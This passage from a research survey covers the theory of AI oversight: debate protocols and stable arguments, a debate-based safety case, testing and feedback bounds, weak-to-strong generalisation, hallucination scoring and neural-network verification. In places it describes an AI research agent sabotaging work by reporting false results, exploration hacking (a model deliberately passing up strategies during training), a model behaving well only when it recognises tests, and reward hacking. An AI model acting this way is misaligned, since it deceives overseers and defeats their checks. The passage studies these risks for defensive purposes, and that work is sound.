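where each gate may run Alice's own algorithm. This is reasonable if both debaters are copies of the same model. But the number of subclaims per round has to be small, since 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, and leaves open whether ordinary training would find one.

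### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest Alice faces a new difficulty when a true claim depends on, say, 100 subclaims that all have to be true. Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. Bob is then completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice has almost nothing to win by correcting any of them.

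Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer to a subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. In the argument with 100 necessary subclaims, ρ is 100. But suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

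Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If both conditions are met, an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average score that a lying Alice can't reliably reach. Developers could then tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects it even when it is true. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't make lying safer for Alice.

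The first version of this paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition to use the separate probability of each subclaim.

Barnes was impressed by the formal model, but objected that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol could always be made safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 was how to accept long honest arguments that look just like dishonest ones, and the new protocol rejects many of these honest arguments.

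The objection holds for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. A mathematical proof is the clearest case, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for the mathematical parts of an argument. They expect stable arguments to be common in empirical science and law, where conclusions often rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody has yet measured how many of the questions developers care about have stable arguments. The theorem adds to the 2020 discussion a precise condition under which an honest argument can win.

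### How far stability can take a debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

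Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. At most 49 papers can support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of picking one she lied about. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could have changed the majority and Bob's chance might have been only one in 50, so the rules let Bob reject that argument.

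The general calculation gives exactly the stability number ρ, which researchers in another part of complexity theory already knew as fractional block sensitivity. If the debate has *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is one in 1,024, so about 3,100 repetitions would catch the lie 95 per cent of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion of them.

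This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Bob can also follow the same strategy against every opponent, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is less than one half, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ answers from the oracle, even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's entire argument. In the factoring debate, for example, each claim splits into two halves, and one false half is enough to make the claim false, so ρ is 2. After ten rounds ρᵈ is 1,024, which is the number of answers needed to check every range.

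The lower bound strengthens Barnes's objection, because within this framework better rules can't make debate work for the sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get further by using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, or by assuming something about human judgement beyond the answers that people give.

Stability can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen and colleagues study computations whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. With ε = 1 per cent, a prover can change the result only by giving false answers to more than 1 per cent of the questions. A judge who checks 300 answers at random will then find a false one at least 95 per cent of the time.

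Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest prover could alter the record after learning what the judge wants to check. In one version, Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover first send short checksums of the record. Another version, secure only against provers with limited computing power, needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε. Chen and colleagues argue that avoiding debate is worthwhile because debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them telling the truth.

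However, their protocols require a complete description of the computation at the start, while Alice can extend a debate as it proceeds. They also propose making a task less sensitive to errors by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps only if the people don't all make the same mistake. Another protocol, for oracles with a particular algebraic structure, needs a single query. It could apply to a database, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

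### How little the judge needs to read

If the debaters are all-powerful, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to look at. Suppose a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify this gate, then its output and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. In general the judge needs at most

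log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, are essentially those in PSPACE. (Strictly, the class is slightly larger, because the algorithm may use a short hint that depends only on *n*.) If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no judge can manage with fewer than log₂ *n* bits. Finding a question in NP that needs even log₂ *n* + 6 would show that its circuits must have at least 8*n* gates, which would have been a record when the paper appeared.

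This result removes the worry that the judge of a debate might have to read most of a very long transcript. It doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes an all-powerful Bob who can find any flaw. It also measures how many bits the judge reads rather than how much effort judging takes, and a person may need a lot of background knowledge to judge one short statement.

### Learning what the judge will accept

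Most of these theorems assume that the debaters can already predict the judge. In practice, they would have to learn from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem. In each round, one debater proposes an answer, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they have, and they never see the correct answer. The paper defines the debate learning dimension, which equals the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they cooperate and don't use randomness.

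Playing to win can prevent learning. In one example, all possible judges agree on the right answer to every question except one, but the argument that persuades the judge varies unpredictably between questions. Debaters who cooperate to find the right answers make at most one mistake, while those who each try to do as well as possible against the other can be wrong half the time, however long they play.

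How developers score the debaters matters too. A debater facing an unbeatable argument will lose whatever it replies. If it aims to minimise losses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, including always conceding. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the losses a debater could have avoided, which they call regret. The number of wrong answers then never exceeds the two debaters' total regret.

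Mistakes by the judge do more damage than in ordinary learning. If the dimension is *d* and the judge is wrong in *k* rounds, in some cases the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*. There is a randomised strategy that always makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels, *k* false labels eventually add little more than *k* mistakes.

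These results show that the earlier guarantees about ideal play are little help in predicting how many errors occur while the debaters are learning, or what happens if the judge is sometimes wrong. But they are worst-case results, and the examples are small artificial problems, so they don't show that adversarial training will fail for language models. Researchers have tested that separately.

### What a safety case would need besides the theorem

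A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and continues to train it while it is in use. The argument has four parts:

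1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems about debate bear mainly on the second part. Buhl and colleagues wrote with prover-estimator debate in mind, before its first version came out and before anyone found the error in it. Even with the corrected theorem, they must assume that Alice can find stable arguments for most of the relevant questions. They must also assume that human judgements are reliable on the questions that reach a person. To make this more plausible, they limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements.

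The first part could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that never uses a particular strong counterargument will not learn to use it, and its opponent will not learn to answer it. A developer would need evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards this way. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, holding Alice fixed while training Bob further to beat Alice. If Alice's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that Alice had not been holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they expect that doing so will require new methods for examining the model's internals.

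The last two parts depend on a setting in which a few bad decisions cannot do great damage. Suppose one bad decision does at most *D* damage, and the system makes *k* decisions between one round of retraining and the next. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss over *N* decisions, compared with an aligned system's, grows no faster than *Dk*√*N*, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But if a single decision could be catastrophic, *D* is so large that the bound is useless.

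Buhl and colleagues try to keep *D* small by restricting what the agent can do. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how far the agent can coordinate its actions over time. The first copy could still try to persuade people of something false, and the second could put false results in its paper, so the safety case also assumes the system is not extremely superhuman. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis.

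## Bounds on how much feedback and testing oversight needs

A safety case like the one for debate needs evidence that a system rarely makes errors. The most direct way to get this evidence is to test the system many times and count the failures. The number of tests needed can be calculated exactly, as long as the tests resemble real use.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from the same source. The chance that the model passes every test is

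(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *e*^(−*pn*).

If *pn* is 3 or more, this chance is below 5 per cent, because *e*⁻³ is 0.0498. If the model passes all *n* tests, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This gives the earlier figure of 3,000 prompts for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests, or 6.9 million for 99.9 per cent confidence. If the model fails once during testing, 95 per cent confidence takes about 4.7 million tests.

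The bound holds for a network of any size and requires no knowledge of how the model works, but the tests must be independent. If the three million prompts were made by rewording 10,000 originals 300 times each, they might provide little more information than 10,000 tests, which can certify only a rate of 3 in 10,000.

The tester also has to recognise failures. If a judge misses a fraction *m* of them at random, the bound weakens to 3/((1 − *m*)*n*). A judge who misses nine failures in ten needs 30 million tests instead of three million. If the judge can never recognise some kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal how common it is. Testing therefore depends on scalable oversight and can't replace it.

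A low failure rate can still mean many failures. A model that answers 100 million prompts a day and fails on one in a million will fail about 100 times a day. If an AI agent will take a billion actions, any of which could be catastrophic, keeping the chance of even one failure below 1 per cent requires a failure rate below one in 100 billion. Showing by testing that the rate is that low takes 300 billion tests without a failure. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another part of the institute's research agenda, lists such high-stakes uses as an open problem. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate very low failure rates from a model's weights rather than by testing.

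### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose real inputs differ from the tests, but no input is more than *C* times as likely in deployment as in testing. The failure rate in deployment is then at most *C* times the rate in testing, so *n* tests without a failure show that the deployment rate is below 3*C*/*n*.

For example, if requests in Welsh make up 1 per cent of real use but only 0.01 per cent of the tests, *C* is at least 100. Three million clean tests then guarantee at best a failure rate below one in 10,000. If users can send something that could never have appeared in the tests, no finite *C* exists and the guarantee disappears. Developers can compare the shares of languages or topics they know about, but not of uses nobody has thought of.

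Testing is particularly unreliable when the model can recognise tests. Suppose every test contains a telltale sign, such as an invented company name, and the model behaves well whenever it detects one. It will pass all three million tests even if it fails every time in deployment. If the model recognises only a fraction *r* of the tests, and the others resemble real use, the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*), but *r* can't be determined from the test results. With *r* at 99 per cent, only 30,000 of the three million tests are informative, which again gives a bound of one in 10,000.

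Aaronson hopes that theorists can explain why models often perform well on inputs unlike those in training, perhaps because training favours rules that use few features or that separate categories by a wide margin. Predicting what a model will do on new inputs requires some assumption of this kind because, as UK AISI points out, infinitely many functions fit any training set and disagree elsewhere.

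Adjusting a system while it runs can remove the need for assumptions about its inputs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that makes an agent more cautious after each violation, which keeps the average violation rate near a chosen target for any sequence of inputs. However, someone has to observe every violation, and a single one may be enough to cause a disaster.

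### How many human comparisons training needs

Human feedback raises a similar problem, because people can compare only a small share of the answers a model might give. Most theory about learning from comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer *a* a reward *r*(*a*), and assumes that a person prefers *a* to *b* with probability

*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*)).

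If the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer wins 73 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is higher by 3.

The model treats disagreement as random noise around a single scale of quality. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. More labels make the estimate of this mistaken reward more precise.

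Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked how good a model's answers will be after it learns a reward from *n* comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the prompt and answer. Leaving out a small correction, their bound on the average reward lost, compared with always giving the best answer, is

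*c* · κ · √((*d* + log(1/δ)) / (γ²*n*)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *c* is an unspecified constant. The number γ becomes very small if rewards can differ a lot, because a comparison that nearly always comes out the same way reveals little about the size of the difference.

The factor κ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best answers. If a relevant feature differs between the two answers in only one comparison out of 10,000, κ can be about 100. Since the bound depends on κ/√*n*, offsetting this takes 10,000 times as many labels. In effect, only the comparisons in which the feature differs provide information about it.

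Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which adding more labels of the wrong kind never helps. Suppose, for instance, that inventing a source lowers an answer's reward by 1 and politeness raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | Invents a source | Polite | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B thousands of times, but B with C only once. B has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, standard training scores inventing sources as good, and the model gives answer A. Further comparisons of A with B show only which is more polite, because both answers invent a source, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many of these comparisons people make.

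A more cautious method subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of any answer whose features the data cover poorly. The penalty is small for politeness, which is covered by thousands of comparisons, and large for invented sources, which are covered by only one. As the number of comparisons grows, the method comes to choose D, although no labeller saw D. The bound above applies to this method. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor on every problem with a given κ, so the dependence on coverage is unavoidable.

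*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar result for a more general setting. If the data cover everything the best strategy would do, a learner with enough data can come arbitrarily close to that strategy. Otherwise, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the strategy that produced the data.

Developers know *n* and *d* but not κ, because computing κ exactly would require knowing the best answers, which training is supposed to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends approximate measures of coverage. The other obstacle is the assumption that rewards are linear in fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network, whereas OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, could also adjust the earlier layers. The bound that Zhu and colleagues derive for such nonlinear rewards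 contains a term that does not shrink to zero however many labels people provide.

InstructGPT's training already penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, which is a rough form of the cautious method, so the theory explained an existing practice. It isn't the only possible explanation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses training with this kind of penalty and proves that no further caution is needed, as long as the data covers the relevant answers.

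### Collecting comparisons as the model improves

Coverage can improve during training if people label new answers from the current model instead of relying on a fixed dataset. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compared the two approaches. Write *K* for a measure of how badly the starting model covers the target behaviour, and ε for the acceptable error. Up to constants, the number of labels needed is

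*K*/ε² with a fixed dataset, and *K* · ln(1/ε) with fresh answers.

For an error of 0.01, the first is 10,000*K* and the second is about 4.6*K*. After a large enough first batch, the updated model gives answers closer to the target. Comparisons between those answers are more informative, which improves the next update further.

Even with this saving, the number of labels depends on *K*, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target. Kim and colleagues also describe a way to choose pairs of answers in advance so that training takes two rounds and the number of labels no longer depends on *K*. Both results assume that the features are fixed and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The second assumption becomes less plausible as the model improves, because people have to keep judging its new answers correctly.

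This theory, too, came after experiments had shown that fresh answers work better. But it gives developers a reason to spread a labelling budget over several rounds, and they can check whether this helps without knowing *K*.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

If people can no longer judge a model's answers well, their labels will contain many mistakes. OpenAI researchers simulated this situation in 2023 by training a model at the level of GPT-4 on labels from one at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model made fewer mistakes than the weaker one. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and several groups have tried to explain when it happens.

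Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a simple formula for tasks in which the model predicts a number. Write *f* for the true answers, *w* for the teacher's and *s* for the student's after training, and let *d*(*g*, *h*) be the average squared difference between *g* and *h*. Then

*d*(*s*, *f*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *f*) − *d*(*s*, *w*).

The last term is the misfit, which measures how far the student's predictions remain from the labels it trained on. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

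The proof represents each possible set of answers as a point, and everything the student could learn as a region. Training moves the student to the point *s* in the region that is closest to *w*. Suppose that the region contains *f* and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then the lines from *s* to *w* and from *s* to *f* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from *w* to *f* is at least the squared distance from *s* to *w* plus the squared distance from *s* to *f*.

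The region is convex if developers train only the last linear layer of the student, but usually not if they train the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

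Measuring the misfit requires only the two models' answers. But the theorem also assumes that the student could learn the true answers exactly, and nobody can check this without knowing some of them. The assumption matters a great deal. When Charikar and colleagues had the stronger model teach the weaker one, the misfit matched how much *worse* the student was than its teacher.

They also tested the formula on chemistry data, using eight small teachers and one large student. In one task, the models predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Of the eight resulting students, the one with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit was also the most accurate. But its error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90, and the other seven also exceeded their limits. A more general version of the theorem allows for this by adding error terms, but those terms are hard to estimate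 for a real model.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved that data without true labels can't determine whether a student will improve on its teacher. They constructed two situations with the same inputs, teachers and trained students but different true answers. One student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's in the first situation and 3 lower in the second. Any rule that predicts without true labels whether this student will improve on its teacher must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

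A developer may need only a small number of true labels to choose among *m* teachers or combine them. The number required depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. Li and Cai assume that the student's answers depend linearly on its training labels, which excludes ordinary training of a whole network. Their result still suggests that developers could use expensive expert labels to decide which cheaper source of labels to trust.

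Other theories differ in what gives the student its advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, and stopping training early. Early stopping can work because a student may learn the main pattern in the labels before it learns the teacher's mistakes.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much early stopping can achieve in a simple network with one random layer that training leaves unchanged. If errors are measured so that always answering zero has an error of 1, then

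student's error ≥ (teacher's error)².

A teacher with an error of 0.01 could at best produce a student with an error of about 0.0001. For some simple targets, a student that stops training at the right time comes within a constant factor of this limit. A student that trains to the end only matches the teacher. The right time depends on how complex the true answers are, so a target with both simple and complex parts may have no single right time. The calculation uses an approximation that closely matches simulations but that nobody has fully proved for this network.

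These results give limited reassurance about human supervision. A student improves on its teacher by failing to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, but a very capable model may predict human mistakes accurately. If it fits people's labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The theories also treat the student as a system that fits labels, so they don't rule out a student that behaves well only while people are training it.

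### How much people and AI systems must tell each other

The bounds so far count labels or tests, while Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, measures how much information people and AI systems have to exchange before they agree. The model has *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* objectives, such as being helpful or protecting privacy. Each agent starts with private knowledge and its own expectations about how well an action meets each objective. The agents exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expectations for every objective are within ε of each other.

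Nayebi proves that in some cases any method needs a number of bits at least proportional to

*MN*² log(1/ε),

even if every agent has unlimited computing power. The cost grows with the square of *N* because every pair of agents has to agree.

This bound rules out reaching detailed agreement among all eight billion people, but not among a panel of representatives. For 100 agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or roughly 8 megabytes, ignoring the constant. That is far less than the text developers use to train a language model. For eight billion people and a single objective, the figure is about 50 billion gigabytes.

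The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), similarly recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where errors would do the most harm, which helps only if people can identify those situations. It also argues that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere when there are many possible situations and a limited number of samples, for much the same reason as in the testing bound. If a dangerous situation has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, 100,000 samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

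Developers can choose ε and δ and count the agents, but *M* depends on how they divide human values into separate objectives. If people's views on two objectives are closely related, agreement on one may resolve most disagreement about the other. The formula is also a worst-case bound, so it doesn't show how much communication ordinary people and a model trained on human writing would need. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since an AI system could reach it by persuading people of something false.

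### Why language models guess

Theory has given developers more specific advice about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that some of them are a statistical consequence of learning to imitate text. Leaving out small terms, their bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once − calibration error.

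The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s. If 20 per cent of the observations in a sample are of things that appear only once, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next observation will be of something new. Suppose the sample is a model's training data, and the facts in it are arbitrary, like what a particular person had for lunch. If the model is calibrated, so that its probabilities match the real frequencies, it must give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements that aren't in the data. The data don't show which of these statements are true, and plausible false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

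The result does not apply to facts that follow a pattern, such as sums. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing writing with classification. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to tell them apart. Then

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

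where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ is again a calibration error. A model that can't recognise a valid statement will therefore also produce invalid ones.

These quantities are easier to measure than κ or the number of human objectives. A developer can test calibration directly and estimate how many facts appear only once in the training data, though the estimate requires recognising when two documents state the same fact in different words.

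Neither theorem makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as an imitator of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are uncertain, and that benchmarks discourage such answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Only one of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave any credit for "I don't know".

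They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points.

OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and only 26 per cent incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first. GPT-5 came out before the paper, so this comparison does not show that the paper changed how OpenAI trains its models.

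Some benchmarks have adopted the proposal. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, whose main score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and doesn't change if the model declines to answer. This matches the proposal with a threshold of 50 per cent, except that the proposal also includes telling the model the threshold. Many other benchmarks still report only the share of right answers.

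The theorems' share of the credit is harder to judge. Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and the short calculation above is enough to justify doing so. The lower bounds explain why models so often have occasion to guess, while the scoring rule determines whether guessing raises their score. The work clearly reaches the middle grade, for results that changed what researchers try. It would reach the top grade if it led developers to adopt such scoring in training.

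### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has the more ambitious aim of developing a theory of learning agents that could be used to prove that a particular design is aligned. Guarantees for learning agents usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world correctly, which is unrealistic for an agent that is a small part of the world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than just one. The agent chooses the strategy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can then describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the guarantee still holds if that partial description is correct.

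Other parts of the programme try to define how an agent could infer what its user wants. So far the programme has produced definitions and theorems but no method for training a large model. The main obstacle is computation, because the most general versions consider every possible program as a hypothesis. UK AISI asks whether a more limited language of hypotheses could still favour simple explanations while allowing an agent to plan in polynomial time. Kosoy has proposed candidates. The institute says it knows of no prior work on the question.

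## Formal verification of networks and of what they produce

Testing can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. Formally verifying a network means proving that every input in a stated region leads to an acceptable output. Safety is undecidable for programs in general, but a computer could in principle settle the question for one fixed network. The obstacles are the computing time required and, for alignment, the difficulty of specifying which outputs are acceptable.

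### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The following network has one input and two such neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), for *x* between 0 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

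This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same *x*. For *y* to equal 1, the first neuron would have to output 1, which requires *x* = 1, while the second outputs 0, which requires *x* to be at most 0.5.

We can find the true range of *y* by splitting the problem at *x* = 0.5. Below that point, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Above it, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. Each piece is linear and easy to solve exactly, and combining them shows that *y* lies between 0 and 0.5.

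We had to split because the second neuron was undecided, meaning its input could be negative or positive. Each undecided neuron can double the number of pieces, so 20 of them can produce about a million pieces and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The number of undecided neurons depends on the region as well as the network. If *x* ran only from 0 to 0.4, the second neuron would always output 0 and we would not need to split. Proofs about small changes to one input are therefore much easier than proofs about all inputs.

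### Why no method is fast on every network

A better method might avoid most of these splits, but no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in *Reluplex* (2017) by encoding logical formulas as networks.

Take a formula made of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and use 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Build one such neuron for each clause, and let the network's first output be

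*y*₁ = 1 − (the sum of these neurons).

Then *y*₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could be fractions, such as 0.5, so a second output, *y*₂, adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the inputs *x*, which gives zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether the network can produce *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0 is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

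This is a worst-case result, and tools often do better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved every case, even though a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

### From Reluplex to bound propagation

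Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for the given input. To check whether *y* can reach 0.6 in the example, the solver might first try *x* = 1 with the second neuron outputting 0. This satisfies the linear constraints, but the neuron's input is 0.5, so its output should also be 0.5. Correcting the output lowers *y* to 0.5, so the solver must try another solution. If several repairs fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each linear piece of that neuron's function, and finds that neither has a solution.

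Delaying the splits often makes them unnecessary. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up paper, Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. The main test of Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 neurons each. One property to be checked was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that there is no conflict. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

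The best current tools use bound propagation, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain in detail. Instead of a range of numbers, these tools carry straight-line bounds that still depend on the input. For the second neuron in the example, two such bounds are

*x* − 0.5 ≤ ReLU(*x* − 0.5) ≤ 0.5*x*.

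Subtracting these from *x* gives 0.5*x* ≤ *y* ≤ 0.5, which yields the true range, from 0 to 0.5, without splitting. The bound ReLU(*x* − 0.5) ≥ 0 is also correct, but it shows only that *y* ≤ 1. Because the choice of line affects the result, a tool called α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still inconclusive, it splits on an undecided neuron and computes new bounds for each piece, handling thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

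### What the tools could prove in 2026

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the competition's main track. A tool solves a case by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 solved cases, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by violation. The table gives its results on some of the test sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
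| Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | No unsuitable advice in specified situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 200 categories | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 177 of 200 |
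| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

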